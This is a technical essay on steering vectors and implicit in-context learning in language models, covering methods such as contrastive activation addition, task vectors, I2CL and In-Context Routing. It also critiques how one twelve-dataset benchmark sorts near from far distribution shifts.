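# Testing Steering Vectors on Near and Far Distribution Shifts

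## Steering vectors and what is fitted when one is made

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers have built steering vectors that make a model more or less sycophantic, more or less likely to refuse a request, or better at a task for which people would otherwise put worked examples in the prompt. They derive each vector from data on one task or a handful of tasks, and often hope that it will help on others. Testing whether it does requires tasks at different distances from the original data, and measuring those distances requires knowing what the data determined.

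### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in which each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part moves information between tokens. It has 32 attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

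Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the last token's vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. Activations are the numbers in it, or in any other intermediate result. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. On a test with a fixed set of answers there is no need to let the model write anything: one compares the logits of the allowed answers, "A" against "B" for instance, and takes the highest.

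### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". The solved pairs are called demonstrations, and a prompt that contains them is a few-shot prompt. "Corn →" alone is a zero-shot prompt, and it does not indicate that the task is to name a colour. In-context learning occurs when a model picks up the task from the demonstrations with no change to its weights.

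Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompting on nine text classification datasets. Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% zero-shot and 76.4% few-shot, usually with five demonstrations per class. The zero-shot figure is far above what "Corn →" would get, because their prompts include cues such as "Answer Type:" and the model only has to choose among the listed labels. Demonstrations lengthen every prompt, however, and the score depends on which ones are chosen and in what order. Implicit in-context learning aims to reach the few-shot score with a zero-shot prompt by replacing the demonstrations with an adjustment inside the model. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes this aim a criterion, counting a vector as successfully formed when its score is close to the few-shot score and higher than the zero-shot one.

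### The steering equation

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an experimenter can add to it too:

$$h' = h + \beta v$$

Here $h$ is the activation that the model would have computed without steering, at some layer and token. The steering vector $v$ has the same dimension as $h$. The strength $\beta$ is a single number. Zero leaves the activation unchanged, and a negative value pushes it in the direction opposite to $v$. The model uses the result, $h'$, in the rest of its computation.

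In *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) write the same equation with indices for layer and token, though their own method, In-Context Routing, adjusts attention scores instead. In their equation, $h$ has both indices but $v$ has only the layer index, so at a given layer the model gets the same vector at every token and for every question. It is far from obvious whether one fixed vector can suit kinds of questions that were not used to choose it.

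### Three ways of obtaining the vector

The simplest recipe is a mean difference between contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, take a two-option question, append the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour, and record the activation at that letter. They do the same with the opposite letter, subtract, and average over the dataset $D$:

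$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ the two answers. The question is the same in both halves of a pair, so most of what it contributes should cancel.

Task vectors and function vectors come from few-shot prompts. To make a task vector, Hendel and colleagues run a few-shot prompt that ends with a dummy query and store the activation at the final arrow after some layer. They then replace the activation $h$ at the same place in a zero-shot prompt with the stored one, which is equivalent to adding the difference between the two. On 18 small tasks, this kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% with no vector. To find the attention heads that carry a task, Todd and colleagues shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, replace one head's output with its average over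 intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, ten in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Adding it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, counting only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations.

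In the third family, labelled data trains or calibrates the adjustment.

- I2CL, the method of Li and colleagues, averages activations over the demonstrations and then runs gradient descent on those same demonstrations. The descent sets four numbers per layer, which weigh the averages against the model's own activations.
- Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, train the vectors themselves, one per layer, each with a weight. The training pulls the model's output without demonstrations towards its output with 32 of them, and a second term rewards the correct answer.
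- Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M²IV*, give the attention part and the MLP part of each layer separate vectors. They use a similar mix of imitation and labels, with a further term that coordinates the two parts, and train a new set for each dataset and model.

LIVE and M²IV were designed for models that take images as well as text.

These methods train very different numbers of parameters. I2CL optimises 128 on Llama 2 7B, while LIVE optimises 131,104 on a model of similar size. But even 128 parameters can do more than imitate a prompt. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, Llama 2 7B scored 51.4% zero-shot and 52.6% few-shot, so the demonstrations barely helped when used as a prompt. I2CL reached 73.8% with the same demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that calibration corrects a weakness of the model on this task. That seems right, and it makes I2CL look like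 a very small fine-tuning run, which can fit the task at hand as other fine-tuning runs can.

### Everything that gets fitted

Steering a model requires choosing a layer, a strength and a token position as well as a direction. Some methods also add a controller that varies the steering from one input to the next. Each choice can make the result depend on the fitting tasks, which are the tasks whose data was used to make it.

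A steering vector captures any consistent difference between the sets of activations it is computed from, including unintended ones. If the sycophantic answer were always "A", the mean difference would partly push the model towards "A". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters to prevent this. They still found that the effect depended on which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the target behaviour, and that the favoured option varied between datasets. On several datasets, the vector moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. Braun compared seven ways of wording the training prompts and found that they produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, although the vectors worked about equally well. For function vectors, the choice of attention heads is also fitted, and Todd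 and colleagues make that choice by averaging over many tasks.

Researchers normally choose the layer by trying them all and keeping the best. Hendel and colleagues do this on a development set. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a separate search for each task, in which the vector is inserted at each layer and the layer is chosen by accuracy on 100 queries. The best layer for one task may work less well for another. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used to report the effect, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The bias is probably small, because all their behaviours peaked near layer 13 in the 7B model, and Tan and colleagues, who used a separate validation split, also settled on layer 13. The layer therefore carries over well for behaviours posed as two-option questions, but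 these results are weaker evidence about other kinds of task.

A steering vector works only within a range of strengths. If the push is too weak, the answer doesn't change, and Panickssery and colleagues had to cap the multiplier because larger values degraded the model's free text. The range depends on the initial gap between the competing logits, and there is no reason for that gap to be the same on sentiment and science questions. When Li and colleagues compared I2CL with an earlier method, the in-context vector, they tuned the earlier method's strength by hand for each task and reported the best score. This favors the in-context vector but doesn't show how well it would work with a single strength for all tasks. In LIVE, strength and direction are largely indistinguishable, because only the product $\beta v$ enters the equation and training fits both factors at once.

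Papers differ on which token positions receive the vector. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token, Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the user's prompt, and I2CL at every token of the query. When the answer is a single label word, the last token before it is a natural place to intervene. But a paragraph of free text has hundreds of tokens, and the effect of a vector strong enough to select a label may fade over them or, if the vector is added at each step, accumulate.

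A controller makes the push depend on the input. For example, *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025) describes a method that gives each attention head its own shift vector and scales it according to the query. *HiFICL* replaces the shift vector with trained artificial entries that each attention head can attend to, so their influence also varies with the query. In principle, a controller could reduce the push on queries where it would do harm. But it is trained only on queries from the fitting tasks, and nothing constrains what it does with a query unlike any of them. It may transfer better than a fixed vector or fail in ways that a fixed vector cannot.

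### In-domain and out-of-domain

A test is in-domain if it uses a fitting task, and out-of-domain if it uses a task that supplied no data for any of these choices. A dataset used only to pick the layer still counts as a fitting task. In the attention-routing paper, Li and colleagues apply the terms to whole datasets. The five they trained on are in-domain, and seven others, with no overlap in source, are out-of-domain.

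Tan and colleagues count a test as "out-of-distribution" even if it keeps the same kind of questions and only adds an instruction to the prompt that encourages or discourages the behaviour. Steering was weaker on average in these tests than on unchanged prompts. Under the dataset-level definition, however, such tests are still within the fitting task, so two papers can both report out-of-domain results but have tested quite different things.

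A steering vector can be tested on new items from the fitting task, on a changed version of that task, or on a new task. Suppose the fitting task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. A new item is another review from the same collection, with the same labels and template. A changed version of the task might ask for five grades of sentiment, use product reviews, or require an option letter instead of a label word. A new task would be, for example, to decide which of two events caused a third.

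Testing on held-out reviews can show that a vector has memorised its examples. This is a real possibility when 131,104 numbers are trained, but unlikely when the vector is an average over hundreds of pairs. The test can detect little else, because the held-out reviews share their label words, template and answer position with the reviews used for fitting. A vector that captured only these shared features would still score well.

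A vector can be very specific to its task. Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the task vector of another. When the prompt demonstrated "next letter" and the vector was for "to uppercase", the model followed the vector on 77% of items. Such a strong effect is useful on the vector's own task, but on a new task it would push the model towards doing the wrong one. A vector might also carry something that many tasks share, such as a tendency to answer with one of the offered options, and that could help well beyond the tasks used to fit it.

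Li and colleagues expect mostly the first from additive vectors, because they are added after attention has already mixed the information from different tokens. This argument relies on a mechanism that is not well understood. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how task vectors arise and what they encode as poorly understood. Tests are therefore needed to determine whether fitting captured something general or something particular to the fitting tasks.

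## A twelve-dataset suite and how it sorts near from far

In September 2025, Li and colleagues released a suite of twelve datasets together with In-Context Routing (ICR), the attention-based method they wanted to test. They fitted ICR on five of the datasets and divided the other seven into a near and a far group. They later revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*. According to its abstract, the revised version still uses twelve datasets. PaperNotes' *In-Context Routing (ICR)*, a summary of the conference version, reports the same scores as the first version for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first version also covers a third model, Llama 3.1 8B.

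### The datasets and the reasons for their placement

In three of the five fitting tasks, the model assigns a label. For AGNews, the label is the topic of a news item. For SST-2, it is whether a sentence from a film review is negative or positive. For TREC, it is the type of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number. The other two tasks are multiple-choice. CSQA has everyday questions with five options, and PIQA gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, one of which makes more physical sense. Li and colleagues chose the five tasks to get roughly even coverage of broad topics, finer distinctions between sentences, and reasoning.

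The near group has three datasets, each representing one moderate change. SST-5 tests finer labels, with five grades of sentiment instead of two. MR, a set of film reviews with two labels, tests a new text domain. In MRPC, the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Li and colleagues count this as a new input format because the sentence tasks used for fitting have only one sentence per input.

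The four far datasets, they argue, depart further in both format and reasoning:

- CB, short for CommitmentBank, gives a pair of texts and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer can depend on small cues of grammar and usage that the fitting tasks don't test.
- COPA describes an event and offers two candidates for its cause or effect. The stated reasons are the choice between a pair of options and the causal reasoning.
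- CREAK asks whether a claim is true, which takes common sense combined with knowledge about particular people, places and things.
- AI2SciE consists of elementary science questions. Li and colleagues see these as a step towards multi-hop reasoning, in which one has to combine several facts.

They don't measure any of these distances. In the main text they sort the datasets by "task similarity", and in the appendix by closeness in domain, label space and input format.

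### How In-Context Routing works

ICR changes how much each token draws on the others. In an attention head, every token has a query vector (unrelated to the question in the prompt) and a key vector. The attention logit $A_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query vector and token $j$'s key vector, divided by a constant. A softmax turns token $i$'s logits into weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to mix information from the other tokens. Attention logits are separate from the logits that score the vocabulary at the end of the model.

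In the first stage, Li and colleagues extract a small set of directions. They run the model on 30,000 few-shot prompts, 10,000 from AGNews and 5,000 from each of the other fitting tasks. Each prompt has five demonstrations per class and a new question, all from the same dataset. At every layer, they record the last token's query and key vectors, joined across the heads. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep eight directions each for the queries and keys.

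To explain why these directions should relate to in-context learning in general, Li and colleagues model the variation within each dataset as the sum of a part common to all datasets, a part specific to that dataset, and noise. If the specific parts point in sufficiently different directions, pooling the datasets dilutes them, while the common part adds up and dominates. Five datasets is not many for this kind of averaging. PCA also normally subtracts the overall mean first, and the differences between the five datasets' averages can then take up as many as four of the eight directions. Those directions would distinguish AGNews from PIQA, for example, rather than capture what they share. The method also doesn't subtract zero-shot activations, so some directions may reflect how last-token activations vary in any prompt. The directions do carry something useful, since random ones did worse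 out of domain, but the claim that they represent in-context learning is a hypothesis.

The second stage trains a router. A small, frozen text encoder called MiniLM turns the question into a vector, and two little neural networks turn that vector into settings for the language model. One network produces a weight $\alpha_m$ between −1 and 1 for each of the eight directions at each layer. The other produces a gate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each attention head. The new logit in a given head is

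$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{m=1}^{8} \alpha_m\,(q_i \cdot u_m)(k_j \cdot w_m)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the joined query and key vectors, and $u_m$ and $w_m$ are the $m$-th directions for queries and for keys. In the matrix notation of the paper, this is

$$\tilde A = A + \gamma\,(QU_q)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,(KU_k)^\top$$

Each term of the sum is large only if token $i$ has a large component along $u_m$ and token $j$ has a large component along $w_m$. If the two components have the same sign and the weight is positive, the term makes token $i$ attend more to token $j$. For example, if a token attends equally to two others and the correction adds 1 to one of the logits, its attention shifts from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The two PCAs are separate, so $u_m$ and $w_m$ are paired only by rank, with the direction of third-largest variation among queries matched to the direction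 of third-largest variation among keys.

Li and colleagues train on 25,000 labelled questions without demonstrations, 5,000 from each fitting task. The main objective rewards the correct answer. Smaller terms penalise predictions that are less certain than the unsteered ones, and keep the weights and gates small. The language model stays frozen, and the correction acts only in the last third of its layers. At test time, the router sets the weights and gates for each new question (8 weights and 32 gates per layer in Llama 2 7B) without further training.

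ICR changes the proportions in which attention heads mix information. It isn't a steering vector, because it adds nothing directly to the residual stream, and its effect depends on the tokens in the prompt as well as the router's settings. Li and colleagues compare it on all twelve datasets with I2CL, LIVE and M²IV, which do add vectors to activations, although I2CL also rescales the model's own outputs. This comparison can't by itself show how much of a difference in performance comes from acting on attention and how much comes from responding to the input.

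Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) provide some evidence on the second factor in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*. Their method adjusts the output of attention with one part that depends on the current token and one that is fixed. Averaged over the same twelve datasets, Llama 3.2 3B scored 73.5% zero-shot, 80.7% with both parts, and 72.8% with a version that had only a fixed vector at each layer. They fitted and tested each adjustment on the same dataset, so the fixed vectors failed to help even when they didn't have to transfer. These vectors were plain averages of the differences that demonstrations make, and other recipes for a fixed vector did better than zero-shot in the same experiment.

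### The test protocol

Li and colleagues test on 500 randomly chosen items per dataset, or on the full test set where it is smaller. They score the model by comparing the logits of the allowed answers, each a single token. A steered model therefore can't fail by rambling or inventing a label, and a vector that would make free text incoherent could still get a decent score. The score also doesn't measure whether the model has learned to stay within the allowed answers, which demonstrations normally teach.

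The paper reports averages over three random seeds, but the figures look more like single runs. Excluding CB and COPA, which have smaller test sets, ICR has thirty scores, from ten datasets and three models. All thirty are multiples of 0.2, the step size for one run of 500 items. An average of three runs with different results would round to such a multiple only about a third of the time. Either the seeds made no difference to the number of correct answers, or the table shows one run. The appendix does mention a fixed seed of 42. ICR's TREC score on Llama 2 7B is also slightly inconsistent, at 83.8% in the main comparison and 82.2% in a second one against older methods.

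The few-shot column mixes two procedures. On the fitting tasks, the prompt contains five demonstrations per class from the dataset under test. On the other seven datasets, it contains three-shot examples from each of the five fitting tasks. A prompt for COPA, for example, contains solved items about news topics and film reviews, but none about causes. This is a sensible control for a method that has only seen the fitting tasks, but it is not the upper bound that "few-shot" usually suggests, so ICR can beat it without beating demonstrations from the task itself. On CREAK, the borrowed demonstrations lowered accuracy for all three models, by 18 points on Qwen2.5 7B. When Woo and colleagues used demonstrations from CREAK itself, few-shot prompting raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points on the three models in their main comparison. The models differ between the two papers, but the demonstrations probably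 explain a gap that wide.

The seven datasets may not have been kept strictly out of the fitting. Li and colleagues report no separate validation data for choosing the number of directions or the layers, and their ablations compare the options on the test datasets. With Llama 2 7B, four directions did about as well as eight on the fitting and near tasks but clearly worse on the far ones. If that result is why ICR uses eight, then the setting was chosen partly using the far datasets, which makes them fitting tasks too under a strict definition.

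Woo and colleagues reused the twelve datasets and the 500-item limit but dropped the near/far split. They fit each dataset separately and average the results of five runs. An average over the twelve datasets may therefore involve seven transfers or none, and the two kinds of average aren't comparable, even for the same model.

### How did the baselines get to the new tasks?

In the first version, the appendix contradicts the tables. Li and colleagues write in the description of the datasets that they compare ICR only with zero-shot and few-shot prompting on the out-of-domain sets, because existing vector methods need labelled examples from the task and are "not directly applicable". A page later they write that they selected I2CL, LIVE and M²IV for out-of-domain evaluation because these involve calibration or training. The tables give scores for all three on every out-of-domain set. The first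 passage may be left over from an earlier draft.

Even so, neither passage explains what data they fitted the baseline vectors on. They might have pooled the five fitting tasks and made one vector from the mixture. They might have made one vector per fitting task and picked one for each new dataset, in which case it matters who picked it and whether they looked at the labels. Or they might have fitted new vectors on labelled data from each target dataset, in which case the baselines didn't transfer anything. The abstract describes the earlier methods as needing "task-specific retrieval or training", which is compatible with the last two. In the I2CL paper, Li and colleagues present task similarity and transfer between tasks as uses of their method, which suggests a fourth possibility. The attention-routing paper mentions a hyperparameter search for the baselines but doesn't name the data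 used.

If the vectors came from pooled data, I2CL was used in a way it was not designed for, since it normally summarises the demonstrations of one task. The size of the pool would also matter, because ICR's router had 25,000 labels and I2CL normally has a handful per class. If the vectors came from the target datasets, ICR's lead would be more impressive, because the baselines would have used labels from those datasets and ICR did not. But the baselines' scores would then not show how far steering vectors generalise.

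Neither small gains nor losses reliably show whether a task differs from the data a vector was fitted on. The vector methods mostly stay within a few points of zero-shot accuracy on the shifted tasks, but I2CL also gained only 1.4 points with Llama 2 7B on CSQA, a task it was supposedly fitted on. Woo and colleagues fitted I2CL to each of the twelve datasets separately, and it still scored below zero-shot Llama 3.2 3B on nine of them. Li and colleagues found that I2CL fell below zero-shot accuracy in eight cases on Llama 3.1 8B and read these as a failure to generalise, but some may occur because I2CL works poorly on instruction-following or newer models, with or without a shift.

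Anyone who reuses the suite should state, for each vector and target dataset, where the labels came from and who chose the steering strength.

### Checking the sorting against the templates

Li and colleagues publish the prompt template for every dataset, so the datasets can be compared attribute by attribute. In the table, "word" means the model picks a label such as "positive", and "letter" means it picks an option such as "A".

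| Dataset | Group | Text | Labels | Answer form | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Fitting | News items | World, Sports, Business, Technology | Word | Topic |
| SST-2 | Fitting | Film reviews | Negative, positive | Word | Sentiment |
| TREC | Fitting | Questions | Abbreviation, Entity, Description, Person, Location, Number | Word | Type of answer wanted |
| CSQA | Fitting | Everyday questions | Five options, new for each item | Letter | Everyday knowledge |
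| PIQA | Fitting | Practical goals | Two options, new for each item | Letter | Physical plausibility |
| SST-5 | Near | Film reviews | Terrible, negative, neutral, positive, great | Word | Sentiment |
| MR | Near | Film reviews | Negative, positive | Word | Sentiment |
| MRPC | Near | Sentence pairs | Paraphrase, not paraphrase | Letter | Sameness of meaning |
| CB | Far | Text pairs | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | Letter | Whether one text follows from another |
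| COPA | Far | Everyday events | Two options, new for each item | Letter | Cause or effect |
| CREAK | Far | Claims | Yes, no | Word | Truth of a claim |
| AI2SciE | Far | Science questions | Up to eight options, new for each item | Letter | School science |

MR hardly differs from SST-2. The two use an identical template, with "Review:" before the text and "Sentiment:" after it, and the same two labels. Li and colleagues write that MR shifts sentiment analysis "to the movie-review domain", but they also describe SST-2 as sentiment classification on movie reviews, so the domain does not seem to change. SST-5 is not fully independent of the fitting data, since it comes from the same 2013 collection as SST-2, although the paper states that the seven test sets are disjoint from the training sources.

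Two of the far datasets are close to a fitting task in format. COPA's template matches PIQA's except that PIQA puts the word "Goal:" in front. Both list options A and B and ask for a letter, so the choice between two options is not new in COPA, contrary to the appendix. AI2SciE uses CSQA's template with room for three more options. A vector that only made the model answer with a letter would still be of some use on both datasets. The judgement required does change, though even that is debatable for AI2SciE, because many school science questions ask for a single fact, much as CSQA does. CREAK is the only far dataset whose answer words, "yes" and "no", appear nowhere in the fitting tasks.

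The strangest split is between MRPC, which is near, and CB, which is far. Both show two pieces of text and ask for a letter with a fixed meaning, so "A" is always "Paraphrase" in MRPC and always "Entailment" in CB. No fitting task uses letters this way. CSQA and PIQA use letters, but their options change with every item, and the tasks with fixed labels use words. MRPC and CB also both ask how the meanings of two texts relate, which no fitting task does. PaperNotes counts four near and three far datasets in the conference version, which would fit a move of CB into the near group, but it doesn't list the groups and may have miscounted.

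ICR's behaviour also departs from the near/far split in the same places. When Li and colleagues measured how strongly the router used each layer, MRPC and CB had nearly parallel profiles. When they compared the weights on the eight directions, COPA and AI2SciE resembled CSQA and PIQA, while MR resembled SST-2 and TREC. They take this as a sign that the router adapts to the kind of reasoning a task needs. The similarities could equally reflect wording and layout, because the router's only information about a task is MiniLM's embedding of the text.

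The sorting is most defensible as a ranking by the kind of judgement each task requires, which is not among the three criteria in the appendix. By that criterion, SST-5 and MR are near, CB, COPA and CREAK are far, AI2SciE is arguable, and MRPC belongs with CB. Sorting by format would instead put COPA and AI2SciE among the nearest sets and MRPC among the furthest. A loss on CB could therefore come from the paired texts, the fixed letters or the judgement, whereas a loss on COPA is much harder to attribute to format.

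## Deciding how far a test set is and changing one thing at a time

COPA is a far test of judgement but a near test of format, so calling it simply "far" leaves out the similarity in format. Statistics has terms for the separate ways two datasets can differ. These terms make clear what a test set changes and what it holds fixed, though they don't measure how far apart the datasets are.

### The formal kinds of shift

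Let $x$ be an input, such as a film review, and $y$ the right answer for it. Each dataset is a sample from a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

$p(x)$ describes which texts appear, $p(y)$ describes how often each answer is correct, and $p(y\mid x)$ describes how the answer depends on the text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the first three shifts in this table by which of these changes. In the fourth, the set of possible answers changes.

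| Shift | Changes | Stays | Example, starting from film reviews labelled negative or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | Reviews of kitchen appliances |
| Changed label frequencies (label shift) | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | 80% of the reviews are positive instead of half |
| Changed rule (concept shift) | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The same reviews, with "positive" now meaning toxic |
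| Changed label set | The possible values of $y$ | Often $p(x)$ | The same reviews in five grades |

It's safer to look at which factor changes than at what a paper calls the shift, because the names can mislead. For example, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, uses "label shift" for a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, and counts a changed label set as an extreme case of it.

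Label frequencies can make a steering vector raise accuracy without making the model any better at the task. Suppose an unsteered model gets 80% of positive reviews right and 80% of negative ones. A vector that merely pushes it towards "positive" might change these figures to 95% and 65%. On a balanced test set, accuracy stays at 80%, but if 80% of the reviews are positive, it rises to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%.

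Real datasets rarely differ in only one factor. A new domain can change the correct label for some sentences as well as which texts appear. In the review's example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find covariate or label shift alone insufficient for common adaptation problems, and describes a joint shift that consists of one followed by the other.

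A steering suite tests four departures. A new text domain mainly changes $p(x)$. Finer labels change the label set but keep the underlying quantity, so the new label determines the old one unless the new label is neutral. A new input format changes how the same $x$ is written and, when letters replace words as answers, how $y$ is written. A new kind of judgement changes the rule that assigns labels to texts, $p(y\mid x)$. It usually also brings new texts, which changes $p(x)$, and the review's term for a change in both is "full shift".

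These distinctions take $x$ to be the bare text. If $x$ is the whole prompt, most of them disappear, because a change of task becomes a change of inputs, and the answers to a sentiment prompt and a toxicity prompt no longer conflict. The review makes this point about prompting in general. But a fixed steering vector stays the same whatever the question is. If it strengthens the link between pleasant wording and the answer "positive", it may still do so when the question is about toxicity. The bare text is therefore the more useful choice of $x$ for steering.

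"Near" and "far" describe only a test set's distance from the fitting data, so a far test set can still resemble much of what the model saw in pretraining. Neither label applies to any of the twelve datasets when Woo and colleagues fit a separate adjustment on each. The review has a category, "assumed shift", for studies that claim a shift without checking it, and the original sorting of the twelve datasets arguably belongs there.

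### Attributes, texts, activations and results

The easiest way to rank distances is to compare declared attributes, such as the labels, answer forms and judgements shown in the twelve datasets' templates. This requires no model and exposes weak hold-outs. For example, *ICL-Router* (2025), which describes a system that picks a language model for each query, uses HumanEval as an out-of-distribution test. HumanEval is a new dataset, but the kind of task isn't new, because it consists of programming problems, as does MBPP, which is in the training data.

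Changes in different attributes have no common scale, though. A test set that changes both domain and format is at least as far as one that changes only the domain, but there is no rule for deciding whether COPA is further than MRPC.

Text similarity can put a number on how far a test set is from the training data. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, tried four measures on twelve datasets, three for each of four tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on each dataset and tested it on all three datasets for that task. To measure similarity, they compared 20 training texts with 20 test texts and averaged the 400 scores. Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement that turns one set of text embeddings into another, did best, correlating consistently with BERT's performance in 10 of 12 cases. This is weaker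 evidence than 10 of 12 suggests, because each correlation seems to rest on three test sets, one of them in-domain. A useless measure would correlate in the expected direction about half the time, and Wasserstein distance was the best of four measures. The paper also doesn't say where to set the threshold for "out-of-domain".

Another option is to train a classifier to tell which of two datasets a text comes from. With equal numbers from each, accuracy near 50% on unseen texts means that the datasets are hard to tell apart. But most datasets have features that make them easy to identify. The word "Goal:" in PIQA's template would be enough, so one should strip the templates and match the text lengths first. Even then, accuracy will probably be close to 100% for many pairs, and the measure can't rank those pairs. Both methods also compare only $p(x)$. If the same reviews appear twice, once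 with sentiment labels and once with toxicity labels, their text distance is zero.

Activations might do better, since they reflect what the model does with an input. Some evidence comes from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which steers robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. The method computes one matrix from successful attempts at a task and another from failed attempts. Each matrix keeps the directions in which activations vary most and shrinks the others. The method then combines the two into a filter that keeps what is typical of success and absent from failure, and multiplies the activations by it.

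Miao and colleagues then apply a filter from one task, the source, to another, the target. If $C_s$ and $C_t$ are the failure matrices of the two tasks, the overlap is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_s C_t)}{\mathrm{tr}(C_s^2)}$$

The overlap between two tasks' failures is large when the directions that vary most in the source task's failures also vary in the target's. Across pairs of tasks, this overlap correlated with the gain from the borrowed filter at 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, both simulator benchmarks. Overlap between successes showed no clear relationship with the gain.

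Failure overlap explains 9% and 24% of the variance in transfer gain (the squared correlations), so it is a rough guide. Some of the gains are also too large to fit the main LIBERO results. One unsteered policy there completes a task with cheese and butter in 60% of attempts, yet the best borrowed filter supposedly adds 80 percentage points, which would put the success rate above 100%. Several other tasks have the same problem, so the transfer runs presumably had a different baseline, and I wouldn't rely on the exact correlations.

 

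The measure also requires failures from the target task, so someone must already have run that task and judged the outcomes. For text, this would mean labelled target questions that the unsteered model gets wrong. The measure is therefore fine for explaining a result but awkward for grouping test sets beforehand. The similarity of the unsteered model's behaviour on two tasks can also predict transfer, and measuring it doesn't require access to activations.

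The last option is to rank datasets by transfer itself, which means fitting on one, testing on the others, and calling those with the lowest scores far. People want to know how well steering transfers, but using transfer to define "far" is circular. If far tasks are those on which steering fails, then the finding that steering fails on far tasks can't be false. A method that worked everywhere would have no far tasks, and two methods' "far" scores could come from different datasets. Ranking the datasets with one family of methods and testing another partly avoids this problem. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), which calls the choice of a shift's size "a longstanding open problem", starts from a performance threshold and works out how large a shift it takes to cross it. This avoids the circularity only because it measures the size of the shift separately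 from performance.

Transfer scores depend on other things besides distance. In Pokharel and Agrawal's results, BERT trained on CSQA scored 49% on CSQA and 84% on QASC, another set of multiple-choice questions, presumably because QASC was easier. In their sentiment results, models trained on IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews scored 86–87% on each other's test sets, but every transfer to or from SST-2 scored between 16% and 21%. Guessing would get 50% on these balanced two-label sets, so scores this low suggest that the models could distinguish positive from negative text but were matching them to the wrong labels. The most likely explanation is that SST-2 used the opposite label codes. With the codes reversed, the same predictions would score 79–84%. A ranking by observed transfer would have placed SST-2 far from the other two because of a probable coding error.

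Declared attributes are the best basis for building a suite, even though they lack a scale, because researchers can set them before any results exist. Text distance is a useful check on them, especially when a supposedly new domain may not be new.

### Graded hold-outs

Another option is to hold out larger and larger units of data instead of measuring a distance. Two recent designs do this well, though the first is for robot policies and the second is for model routing, which means choosing a language model for each query.

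Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, change how fast a robot arm moves by mapping activations typical of fast movement onto ones typical of slow movement, or the reverse. They use three LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, with 50 starting states per task, and four settings:

1. Fit on some starting states of one task and test on its other starting states.
2. Fit on all the tasks of a suite together and test on unused starting states.
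3. Fit on some tasks of a suite and test on the rest.
4. Fit on one suite and test on another.

These four settings cover only three distances, because settings 1 and 2 have the same kind of test and differ in the variety of the fitting data. The effect was steadier when the fitting data came from many tasks. With the larger of two policies, the arm still slowed significantly on held-out tasks. In the transfer to the Goal suite, the change was in the intended direction but missed the paper's significance threshold of 0.01, with $p = 0.032$.

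Distance may not be the reason for that. Goal has the most varied tasks, and with the smaller policy the slowdown there was not significant even in setting 1 ($p = 0.09$), the nearest test. A weak result on a far task therefore needs to be compared with steering fitted on that task. Transfer should also be easier here than between text tasks, because "slower" means the same thing whatever the robot is doing.

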